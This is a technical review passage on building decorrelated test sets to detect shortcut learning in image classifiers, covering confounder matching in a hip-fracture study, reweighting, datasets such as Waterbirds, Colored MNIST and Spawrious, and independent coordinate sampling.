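In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) tested one model on sets matched on more and more attributes. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. An algorithm applied to the radiologists' reports identified fractures in 3% of the images. The training set had 17,587 images (572 with fractures) and the test set had 5,970 (207 with fractures), with no patient in both.

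The researchers passed each image through Inception-v3, a network trained on everyday photographs. They compressed its 2,048 output features into 10 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to predict fracture. The same features also predicted all 19 other variables they tried, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Most of these variables were associated with fracture. Hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image model.

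The researchers built the matched sets by keeping the fracture cases and selecting controls with Gower's method, which averages the differences between two patients across numerical and categorical variables. The first set was matched on age and sex, and the next added body mass index, pain and recent falls to cover all patient variables. The last was also matched on hospital variables such as department and scanner. Another set, with randomly chosen controls, had the same size and fracture rate as the matched sets but kept the original associations.

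An earlier version of the study, *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018), also reports the model's sensitivity (the share of fractures it flagged) and specificity (the share of fracture-free images it cleared).

| Test set | Images | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,970 | 0.78 | 74% | 74% |
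| Random controls | 416 | 0.77 | 75% | 77% |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 | 78% | 66% |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 | 75% | 55% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 | 74% | 37% |

The random controls rule out the smaller test set and the higher fracture rate as explanations for the decline. They also show why AUC is a better measure here than precision, the share of flagged images that show a fracture. Precision rose from 9% to 76% between the first two rows only because fractures were more common in the second.

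Matching the controls to the cases on age and sex made little difference to AUC, so a tester who stopped there would have missed the problem. AUC fell significantly when the controls were also matched on symptoms and build. After hospital variables were added, its 95% confidence interval was 0.46 to 0.58, which includes the chance level of 0.5. All the sets contain 207 fracture images, and sensitivity barely changed between them. AUC fell because false alarms among the controls rose from 49 of 209 in the random set to 128 of 204 in the fully matched one.

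Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the patient and hospital variables were the main source of the model's predictions. The step-by-step decline supports this, but matching also changed the mix of patients in the test set. Average age rose from 61 in the ordinary set to about 75 in the matched sets, and the share of patients reporting pain fell from 50% to 25%. AUC barely changed when the age difference first appeared, so age alone can't explain the result. The controls in the last set could still have been harder to read for other reasons, and the study had no reference model trained on matched data.

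The researchers then repeated the test on a fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and fully matched controls. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less demanding, but it shows that a fracture detector can stay accurate when the measured attributes no longer help predict fractures.

Gale and colleagues' model also had a much better chance of learning what a fracture looks like than the New York model. It had twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12% and partly hand-checked labels. Their system first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The New York model received the whole X-ray at 299 × 299 pixels, reduced to 10 numbers, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. With so little information about the bone, the model had little to use besides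 the patient and hospital variables. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger networks trained on sharper images.

### The chest X-ray experiment

The importance weights also work in training, where they make a correlated training set resemble an unconfounded one. Makar and colleagues tried this in their chest X-ray experiment, where sex is the possible shortcut. They removed many images of women without pneumonia from CheXpert, until 90% of the women had the disease and 90% of the men did not. Since 30% of all images show pneumonia, a quarter of the images must show women. These figures determine the proportion of images in each combination of sex and disease, and therefore the weights.

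| Cell | Share of training images | Share if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 22.5% | 7.5% | 0.33 |
| Women without pneumonia | 2.5% | 17.5% | 7 |
| Men with pneumonia | 7.5% | 22.5% | 3 |
| Men without pneumonia | 67.5% | 52.5% | 0.78 |

The effective sample size is about 43% of the number of images. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 network in several ways and tested each version on data with the same correlation as the training data and on data where sex and pneumonia were independent. Some versions included a penalty that grows when the network's internal features differ between women and men. The AUCs are averages over five runs.

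| Training method | Correlated test | Independent test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Weights | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Penalty within each label, without weights | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| REx, another invariance penalty | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Reweighting improved on ordinary training in both tests, but the reweighted model's score still fell by 0.17 when sex stopped predicting pneumonia. Makar and colleagues show that weights alone would remove reliance on the shortcut if training data were unlimited. With limited data, the weights make the result unstable. Only one training image in forty showed a woman without pneumonia, and each of these counted seven times. A large network might memorise these images instead of learning a rule that works for other women without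 pneumonia.

The drop in AUC is a poor guide to which model is best. REx lost only 0.03 but had the lowest AUC on both tests. The model with weights and penalty did best on the independent test despite losing 0.10. The table lacks a network trained on independent data, so it doesn't show how much of that 0.10 was avoidable.

### Choosing the set to compare with

Comparing a network's performance on a balanced test set and another test set can miss a shortcut if the other set doesn't share the training correlation. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs in CheXpert images. They subsampled the training data so that 95% of images followed a correlation between fluid and sex. Their ordinary network had an AUC of 0.79 on both CheXpert's original test set and a balanced subsample,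 but 0.46 on a subsample with the correlation reversed.

The original test set did not have the 95% correlation that the researchers had created in the training data, so it was not a standard test set in the sense used here. Müller and Berens trained a second network on data in which they had oversampled the rare combinations, and it scored 0.88 on the balanced set and 0.84 on the reversed one. The ordinary network's 0.79 was therefore well below an attainable score, which the comparison did not show. A tester could measure the gap itself by holding out part of the subsampled training data before training.

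In *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026) matched both the training and test data. They wanted to detect tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect that doctors usually image in infancy, while control scans come from children of all ages. They used scans with a single type of image reconstruction and paired patients of the same sex whose ages differed by at most half a year. They obtained 42 pairs from 207 source studies, and their main model reached an AUC of 0.829. Age could not have contributed much to that score, because the median age was 0.33 years in both groups. They had no unmatched model for comparison, so the study does not show how much a network trained on the original scans would have relied on age.

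## Building the test set by composing, rendering or editing inputs

Reweighting, subsampling and matching fail when a combination of features never occurs in the collected data. A tester can instead make the missing inputs. The methods range from recolouring a digit to repainting the background of a photograph with a generative model. Methods that produce more realistic inputs usually give the tester less exact control over what changes.

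### Colouring, stacking and pasting

Colored MNIST is built from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) describe in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* how its creators gave the digits 0–4 one label and 5–9 the other, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and then coloured each digit red or green according to its label. In the test set, they reversed the link between colour and label.

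Because some labels are flipped, a model that recognises every digit correctly scores only 75%. If colour matches the recorded label in 90% of training images, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, and a model that uses only colour scores 90% on a standard test. On a decorrelated test, the colour model would score 50% and the perfect digit recogniser would still score 75%, so a score of 70% on that test is close to the best attainable.

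To decorrelate the test set, a tester only has to pick each digit's colour by coin toss. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) uses both an unbiased test set of this kind and one that keeps the training correlation of 95%. The tester can also colour the same digit both ways, so that the two images differ only in colour. But the images are very simple, and Lynch and colleagues object that colour is a poor stand-in for complex features such as backgrounds.

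Each image in Dominoes, another composed dataset, is a photograph of a car or truck stacked on top of a handwritten 0 or 1. The vehicle is the label and the digit is the attribute. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,592 training images for each aligned combination of vehicle and digit and 398 for each conflicting one, a 90/10 split. The test set has 490 images of every combination. Vehicles and digits are evenly divided in both sets, so the test set keeps the marginals and removes only the dependence between vehicle and digit.

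Waterbirds required more work. According to the appendix of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the researchers made it as follows:

1. They took photographs from CUB, a collection of 200 bird species, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl (gulls, puffins and mallards, for example) as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds.
2. They cut out each bird along the outline supplied with CUB.
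3. They pasted it onto a scene from another collection, Places. Water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

This procedure controls the type of background behind each bird. It doesn't match the light, scale or shadows of the two photographs, and a badly drawn outline can leave a rim of the old background around the bird. The Waterbirds training images have the same flaws, so the test images don't introduce them. The flaws could still contribute to a gap if they were worse in some cells than in others, for example if a rim of bright water showed up more against forest.

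*SpurLens* (2025) warns that models which take both images and text may make mistakes on Waterbirds because the pictures look artificial, whatever the background. A model trained on ordinary photographs has not seen such images. All the models it examined did better on some combinations of bird and background than on others, but the possible effect of the artificial look makes the cause of these differences harder to establish.

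### How the Waterbirds splits are composed

Papers that use Waterbirds describe its test set in conflicting ways. The table gives the number of images in each cell.

| Cell | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird over land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird over water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird over land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird over water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

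The counts come from Yazdan Parast and colleagues, except that the number of training images of waterbirds over water is corrected from 1,018 to 1,057. Their figure would make the total 39 short of the 4,795 in the original paper. The original total matches CUB's official training set of 5,994 photographs minus the 1,199 used for validation.

Only the training set has the 95% correlation. The validation and test sets split each type of bird evenly between the backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues chose the even split because the groups with mismatched backgrounds would otherwise have been too small to measure accuracy well. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images and 22% of the test images, so the label frequencies hardly change, although the background frequencies do.

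Some later papers don't distinguish between the splits. *SAGE* (2026) gives the 95% figure for the whole dataset, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* says Waterbirds exists only in biased form. Anyone relying on these descriptions could mistake a score on the published test set for a standard test score. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) correctly states that the test set breaks the shortcut.

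The word "average" causes a similar problem. Sagawa and colleagues weight the accuracy in each test cell by that cell's share of the training set. The result estimates accuracy on a standard test set, even though bird and background are independent in the images used. For the classifier from the first section, which gets 98% of aligned and 60% of conflicting images right, this weighted average would be 96%, while the plain average over the same test images would be 79%. The difference between these averages is close to the gap, but if a paper reports only one of them without naming the weights, readers can't tell which it is.

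### Rendering every combination

In dSprites and Shapes3D, a program draws a simple scene for every combination of a fixed list of factors. These include a shape's orientation and position in dSprites, and an object's size, colour and viewing angle in Shapes3D. A tester can produce any dependence between the factors by sampling these images in the right proportions. Every label is exact and no image has edges left by pasting, but the scenes are far simpler than photographs.

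Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, used such grids to study what networks learn when two factors go together. They drew the two factors, c₁ and c₂, from

p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the factors on the same scale and a smaller σ gives a stronger correlation. They sampled all other factors uniformly. The formula also changes the marginals somewhat. At σ = 0.2, the strongest correlation they used, the smallest and largest values of each factor are only about half to two-thirds as common as the middle ones. A test set drawn uniformly from the grid would therefore change slightly more than the dependence.

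The networks were variational autoencoders, which learn without labels to compress an image into a few numbers, called codes, and rebuild the image from them. Researchers hope that each code will come to represent one factor, a property called disentanglement. Träuble and colleagues measured entanglement with a score that is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the codes.

| Pair of factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Uncorrelated |
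|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D: median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites: median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D (a robot arm): two directions of movement | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D: median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

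Entanglement increased with the strength of the correlation in all three datasets, but the effect was large only in Shapes3D. When the Shapes3D training data were strongly correlated, models typically learned one code that changed size and angle together, along the line of the correlation, and another that captured deviations from that line.

The autoencoders assume that their codes are independent, so if one code controlled size and another angle, the model would generate every combination of the two, including those missing from the training data. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, such a model can match correlated data perfectly only if its codes mix the factors.

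They then broke the correlation between size and angle. They took the least entangled of 180 models trained at σ = 0.2, by a standard disentanglement measure, and gave it images of large objects at small angles, which it had never seen. The model reconstructed them correctly, and their codes extended the pattern formed by the familiar images. A test of reconstruction alone might therefore show little or no gap for a model whose codes still mix two factors, even though a program that read one of the codes as "size" would make errors on the new combinations. This evidence comes mainly from close inspection of a few models, so it doesn't establish how often the codes extend this way.

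The mixing was fairly easy to undo. A linear regression fitted to 100 labelled images cut the Shapes3D score from 0.38 to 0.17 at the stronger correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the weaker one. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often prevented the mixing. Researchers still use these grids. For example, Jung, Lee and Hong evaluated their method on Shapes3D, MPI3D and a similar set of car images in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025).

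### Pairs of digits and pairs of facial attributes

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, tested classifiers at the training correlation, at zero and at reversed correlations. In their first image experiment, each input shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the network has to name both. They made every image in four steps:

1. Draw a pair of labels (3–3, 3–8, 8–3 or 8–8) from a joint distribution with the chosen correlation.
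2. Pick a random image of each digit.
3. Cover parts of each digit with irregular grey patches.
4. Join the two images.

If 3s and 8s are equally common, a correlation of 0.9 means the digits match in 95% of images. The patches are grey because black ones would blend into the background and could turn an 8 into a perfect 3, making the label wrong. Both sides show digits, so the two attributes are the same kind of feature, unlike colour and shape.

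With few patches, ordinary training did well at every correlation. With more patches, accuracy fell once the digits stopped matching. When a half-covered digit could be a 3 or an 8, a network can use the other digit to predict it, but this helps only while the two usually match. Funke and colleagues also trained a network on uncorrelated pairs as a reference, which separates this loss from the difficulty caused by the patches. A linear example in the same paper behaves similarly.

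Their second experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, with smiling and being male as the two attributes. They subsampled existing images instead of composing new ones. At the strongest training correlation, 0.8, most of the men smiled and most of the women did not.

The experiment compared ordinary training with two penalties on the network's internal features. One part of these features represents sex and another represents smiling. The first penalty pushes the two parts to be independent overall. The second pushes them to be independent only among faces that share a value of one attribute, such as smiling faces, so it allows for the correlation between sex and smiling in the data.

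The paper shows most accuracies only in graphs, but gives the error rate in each cell for images with the training correlation. The last three columns below combine those error rates, assuming each attribute is evenly split and accuracy within each cell stays the same.

| Training | Errors in aligned cells | Errors in conflicting cells | Accuracy at 0.8 | At 0 | At −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
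| Ordinary | 4%, 5% | 33%, 49% | 92% | 77% | 63% |
| Overall independence | 24%, 28% | 11%, 26% | 75% | 78% | 81% |
| Independence within values | 9%, 9% | 19%, 25% | 90% | 85% | 79% |

The ordinary network had a gap of about 15 points. It misclassified about 49% of the men who weren't smiling, which barely affected its accuracy at the training correlation because such faces make up about 5% of the images. The network trained for overall independence had a slightly negative gap, but only because it lost so much accuracy on the common combinations. Sex and smiling are correlated in the training data, so features that carry full information about both can't be independent. The second penalty lowered accuracy by about two points at the training correlation and raised it by about seven on the decorrelated set.

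### Generating and editing photographs

Lynch and colleagues generated the dog pictures in Spawrious with the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Their prompts varied the fur colour, pose and time of day as well as the breed and location. After filtering, they kept 3,168 images for each combination of breed and background in a dataset.

An image generator can match the prompt and still change features that aren't in it. It learned from photographs in which features are correlated, so a prompt for snow might also produce a dog with a thicker coat.

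Lynch and colleagues supply two training sets that differ in the percentage of each breed's images showing its main background, so that methods designed to detect unstable correlations can identify the one between breed and background.

| Breed | Main training background (97% or 87%) | Other training background (3% or 13%) | Test background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Desert | Beach | Dirt |
| Dachshund | Jungle | Beach | Snow |
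| Labrador | Dirt | Beach | Desert |
| Corgi | Snow | Beach | Jungle |

Every test image shows a combination that never occurs in training, and breed and background are still perfectly dependent. A tester could generate a decorrelated test set by giving each breed the average background proportions from training (23% desert, 23% jungle, 23% dirt, 23% snow and 8% beach), but 69% of the images would still show unseen combinations. For the training set to cover every combination in the test set, the tester would have to add the missing ones and retrain the network.

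In the hardest version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear in mountains and deserts. The test swaps the two pairs of backgrounds. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels by measuring how well an ordinary classifier did on different combinations. They don't explain theoretically why some combinations were harder, so the levels may partly reflect how hard certain dogs are to see against certain backgrounds.

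Generative models can also edit real photographs. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, use one model to find the object and another to trace its outline. A third, FLUX.1-Fill, repaints everything outside the outline to match a prompt such as "lake" or "forest". The edited image keeps the original label, and the prompt supplies the new background label. They made four versions of each training image and did not edit the test images, but the same steps could create combinations of object and background that a test set lacks.

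Because the object's pixels stay in place, its label is more likely to be correct than in an image generated from scratch. An inaccurate outline can still cut off part of the object or keep some of the old background. Yadav and colleagues name the quality and variety of the generated images as a limitation, and link it to differences between training runs.

*DDB* (2025) also uses a diffusion model to balance the cells, but according to Yadav and colleagues, it repaints the object and keeps the background. In a test set made this way, a label would be correct only if the generator drew the new object convincingly. DDB also works poorly on Dominoes. Yazdan Parast and colleagues found that the small, artificial images made it hard for the diffusion model to produce the rare combinations.

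### Recent scores

Most papers report average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst. The table gives both, in that order, for ordinary training and for the method with the highest worst-group accuracy in each paper's comparison. All the results are from 2026 and use ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained on everyday photographs.

| Dataset | Dependence in the test set | Source | Ordinary training | Best method |
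|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | Yazdan Parast and colleagues | 90.2%, 74.6% | 94.0%, 93.1% |
| Waterbirds | None | Yadav and colleagues | 91.6%, 70.8% | 95.4%, 92.5% |
| Dominoes | None | Yazdan Parast and colleagues | 88.8%, 78.6% | 92.9%, 90.4% |
| Colored MNIST | Reversed | Medina and colleagues | 33.0%, 25.1% | 69.0%, 67.6% |
| Spawrious, easiest one-background version | New pairings | Medina and colleagues | 91.0%, 84.1% | 95.1%, 90.3% |
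| Spawrious, hardest two-background version | New pairings | Medina and colleagues | 77.4%, 54.9% | 82.2%, 66.3% |

Most methods use attribute labels, at least to choose between trained models. On Waterbirds, the best methods are almost as accurate on the worst group as they are on average. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for ordinary training and 86.0% for their method with early stopping. On Colored MNIST, the best average accuracy is six points below the 75% that a model would get by reading every digit correctly.

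In 2023, no method that Lynch and colleagues tried with ResNet-50 passed 70% accuracy on the hardest version of Spawrious. Ordinary training has since passed 70% in experiments by Medina and colleagues, perhaps partly because they started from newer pretrained weights. Their own method's lead is uncertain because its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.7 points over three runs.

Scores for the same dataset are not always comparable. Medina and colleagues also tested on Waterbirds but changed the proportions of the cells, and their ordinary networks had a worst-group accuracy of 23.7%. Even the same method can get different scores on the usual split. For the diffusion method DDB, Yazdan Parast and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 93.0%, a figure they copied from the original paper, while Yadav and colleagues report 88.4%.

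*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) objects that benchmarks like these cover only a few correlations that researchers named in advance. The best vision-language model tested on the paper's broader set of questions answered 37.9% of them correctly.

### How far the benchmarks agree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) tests whether a training method that does well on one benchmark also does well on others. It first compares published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Accuracy on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with accuracy on CelebA, and negatively with accuracy on NICO++, a set of photographs in varied contexts. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

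They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training should do much worse in some cells than in others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To measure similarity, they define

K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, ordinary model)]

where the labels and images come from the test cell with the worst accuracy. The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on rare cells. K is high when this change makes the correct labels in the worst cell much more probable, which suggests that the spurious correlation caused much of the difficulty.

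K depends on how strongly the attribute and the label are associated, and also on how easily a network can learn each of them. Measures of association don't capture the second factor. For example, a network given only greyscale images can't use the colours in Colored MNIST, however strongly they predict the label. As expected, K rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they made the backgrounds harder to recognise by adding noise.

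The table shows some of their results. Spread is the standard deviation in percentage points. A higher value in the last column means that agreement with other benchmarks drops more steeply as their K values diverge.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between cells | Spread between methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
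| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, fails all three requirements. MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, fails the third. Waterbirds does well, but part of its high agreement may come from Citybirds, a copy that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. Two near-identical benchmarks with the same K should agree, whether or not K captures what makes other benchmarks similar.

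Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to calculate K for their own data and choose a method that did well on the benchmark with the closest K. Calculating K requires attribute labels, and errors in those labels made K less reliable.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite the disagreement as part of a wider pattern in which no method does best under every shift. They explain why a spurious feature can be worth keeping. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent causes plus noise, and a model can observe only the second cause and a proxy equal to the first cause minus the second, plus noise of its own. If every cause and noise term has a variance of one, the best prediction from the observed cause alone has a mean squared error of 2, and adding the proxy lowers it to 1.5. If the variance of the proxy's noise then rises by d, the error of the model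 that uses it rises to 1.5 + d/4. Once d exceeds 2, the proxy makes predictions worse, so two benchmarks that disturb it by different amounts can rank the models with and without it in opposite orders.

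## Sampling every raw input coordinate independently

The most literal decorrelated test samples every raw input coordinate independently of the others. A coordinate is one entry of the input, such as a pixel's red value, a column in a table, or the token (a word or part of a word) at one position in a text. The tester needs no attribute labels or image generator.

### Two ways to draw the sample

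Suppose the held-out data form a table with one row per example and one column per coordinate. The tester can shuffle the columns:

1. Put the values of the first column in a random order.
2. Do the same for every other column, with a new random order each time.
3. Read each row of the result as a new example.

Reordering each column separately keeps the values in that column, so the marginals match the held-out data exactly. Using the same order for every column would only rearrange the original examples.

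The tester can also sample from empirical distribution functions. For coordinate i, Fᵢ(x) is the share of examples whose value is at most x.

1. Calculate Fᵢ for each coordinate.
2. For each coordinate of a new example, draw a separate random number uᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. Set the coordinate to the smallest value x for which Fᵢ(x) is at least uᵢ.

Sampling every coordinate independently means copying each one from its own randomly chosen row of the dataset. This can produce any number of examples, but their marginals match the dataset's only up to sampling error. Belrose, Pope and colleagues call this method independent coordinate sampling in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024).

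The table shows the brightness of two neighbouring pixels in four images, on a scale from 0 to 10, and one possible shuffle of the right-hand pixel's values.

| Image | Left pixel | Right pixel | Right pixel after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

Neighbouring pixels differed by 0.5 on average before the shuffle and by 3.5 after it. The second method generates a new image by drawing a random number for each pixel, say 0.10 for the left and 0.62 for the right. The left pixel becomes 1, because a quarter of the left-hand values are at most 1. The right pixel becomes 6, because half of the right-hand values are at most 3 and three quarters are at most 6.

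### Marginals and copulas

Sklar's theorem explains why both methods change only the dependence. It states that any joint distribution function can be written as

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

where F₁ to F_d describe the marginals and C, called the copula, carries all the dependence between coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, C simply multiplies its inputs:

C(u₁, …, u_d) = u₁ × … × u_d

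This is the product copula. Independent sampling keeps every Fᵢ and replaces the original copula with this one.

In the table, half of the left-hand values and half of the right-hand values are at most 3. Both pixels are at most 3 in two of the four original images, so C(0.5, 0.5) is 0.5. After the shuffle, both are at most 3 only in image 2, so C(0.5, 0.5) is 0.25, the product of the two marginal shares. Four rows can't match the product copula everywhere, because C(0.25, 0.25) would have to be 1/16 and any share of four images is a multiple of 1/4. The match is exact on average over all 24 possible shuffles, and a single shuffle of a large table comes close.

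Belrose and colleagues chose the product copula because it gives the distribution with the highest entropy, or least structure, for given marginals. They also used the opposite operation, which changes the marginals and keeps the copula. For example, it replaces each pixel value in a picture of a dog with the value that has the same rank among goldfish pictures. The dog is still recognisable but has reddish fur. A "goldfish" made by independent sampling has the single-pixel distributions of goldfish pictures but no recognisable shape.

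### Keeping a usable label

Shuffling pixels across the whole dataset would also remove their link with the label, so Belrose and colleagues sampled within each class, drawing every pixel of a synthetic goldfish from real goldfish pictures. The test distribution is

p_test(x, y) = p_train(y) × p_train(x₁ | y) × … × p_train(x_d | y)

Each pixel keeps its own relationship with the label, so the pixels still carry information about the label. They are independent within each class but can remain dependent across the whole dataset, because a pixel that gives information about the class also gives information about the other pixels. The best classifier for such data computes the log odds of a class by adding a separate contribution from each pixel.

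Sampling every coordinate independently can make a class easier to recognise. Suppose two equally common classes differ in average brightness by 0.1 standard deviations at every coordinate, and brightness is normally distributed. A classifier using one coordinate would be right 52% of the time. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and if they are independent, averaging them shrinks the noise by a factor of about 55. A classifier using the average would be right 99.7% of the time. If all the coordinates rose and fell together, as neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to do, its accuracy would stay at 52%.

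### Shuffling a block of features

A tester can also move several coordinates together. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach in six small problems that test methods for avoiding spurious correlations. The data come from three environments, which are datasets with different settings and 10,000 examples each. By default, each input has five invariant features, whose relationship with the label holds in every environment, and five spurious ones.

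The training and validation sets follow the same equations. In the test set, the researchers shuffled the spurious features as a block across examples within each environment. This removes their dependence on the label and the invariant features but keeps their dependence on one another. Each label stays with its own invariant features, so it remains correct.

One problem is modeled on pictures of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. The table compares the errors of an ordinarily trained linear model with those of a hypothetical rule that uses only the background. The rule's errors follow from the proportions in the data.

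| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cows | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Animals on their usual background | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Background rule, standard test | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Background rule, shuffled test | 43% | 50% | 42% |
| Ordinary training, shuffled test | 40% | 47% | 40% |
| Reference model, shuffled test | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first environment, 32% of examples have grass. After the backgrounds are shuffled, a rule that predicts cow from grass and camel from sand is wrong on the 68% of cows that get sand and the 32% of camels that get grass, or 43% of all examples. Ordinary training did only slightly better. IRM and IGA, two methods meant to find invariant relationships, both had errors of 43%, 50% and 42% in the three environments, the same as the background rule.

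The reference model, trained on data with randomised spurious features, made no errors, so the animal features were sufficient. The researchers multiplied these features by 0.01, so a model needs large weights to use them, which makes them hard to learn. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) reports that adding a penalty on the variance of the model's output cut the average error on this problem from 42% to 0%. On another of the problems, where the invariant features separate the classes by only a small margin, the error with the same penalty was 49%, compared with 1% for the reference model.

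The reference model matters even more in the regression problem. Ordinary training gave a mean squared error of 1.62 in the first environment and 24.22 in the third. The reference model's errors were 0.05 and 19.93, so most of the error in the third environment would have remained without the spurious features.

Aubin and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error on the validation set, where the spurious features still predicted the label, so they had no reason to prefer settings that ignored those features. De Bartolomeis, Orvieto and Parascandolo (2022), in *Enhancing Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery*, found that established methods could solve one of the problems with better tuning alone, and proposed a harder set. A poor score on the shuffled test can therefore result from the tuning as well as from the method itself.

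Three of the six problems repeat the other three but apply a fixed random rotation that mixes all ten features, so no input column is purely spurious. The spurious features have to be shuffled before the rotation, because shuffling the mixed columns would also damage the invariant features. Photographs present a similar difficulty because the object and the background don't occupy the same pixels in every image.

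### Image classifiers during training

Belrose and colleagues trained image classifiers on real pictures and, throughout training, tested them on synthetic ones. They were testing the distributional simplicity bias, the idea that networks learn simple statistics of their data before more complex ones. First-order statistics are the averages of single coordinates, second-order statistics include the covariances of pairs of coordinates, and third-order statistics include relationships among three.

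They used two modern architectures, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin Transformer V2, in several sizes, and trained for 65,536 steps with 128 images per step. They also checked the results with RegNet-Y, an older network, and a different optimiser. The synthetic test sets preserved different statistics within each class:

| Test set | What it preserves within each class |
|---|---|
| Independent pixels | The distribution of each coordinate |
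| Gaussian | Means and covariances |
| Second order, bounded | Means and covariances, with valid pixel values |
| Third order, bounded | The same, plus three-way statistics |

Independent sampling also preserves each coordinate's variance, which is a second-order statistic, but it sets every covariance between different coordinates to zero within each class. An image with 3,072 coordinates has about 4.7 million of these covariances.

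On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, accuracy on the synthetic images rose early in training and later fell. It peaked first on independent pixels, then on Gaussian images, where the peak was higher, and last on bounded second-order images. Early in training, some models on some datasets were more accurate on independent pixels than on real validation images. One likely reason is that many weak brightness cues become reliable once they are independent, as in the calculation above.

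By the end of training, accuracy on the synthetic images was often below the 10% expected from guessing. If the classes are equally common, a model that gave every image the same label would score exactly 10%. A score clearly below that means the model's predictions still vary with the class statistics but tend to be wrong.

The paper reports most of the accuracies only in graphs, but it gives some figures for a companion experiment. The researchers edited real images so that their low-order statistics matched those of another class, then measured how often models classified the images as that target class. When they changed only the single-pixel distributions, the rate peaked after 512 training steps. When they changed means and covariances, ConvNeXt classified more than 40% of images as the target class after 1,024 steps. For a model unaffected by the edit, the rate would have been well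 below 10%, because it would have kept predicting the original class.

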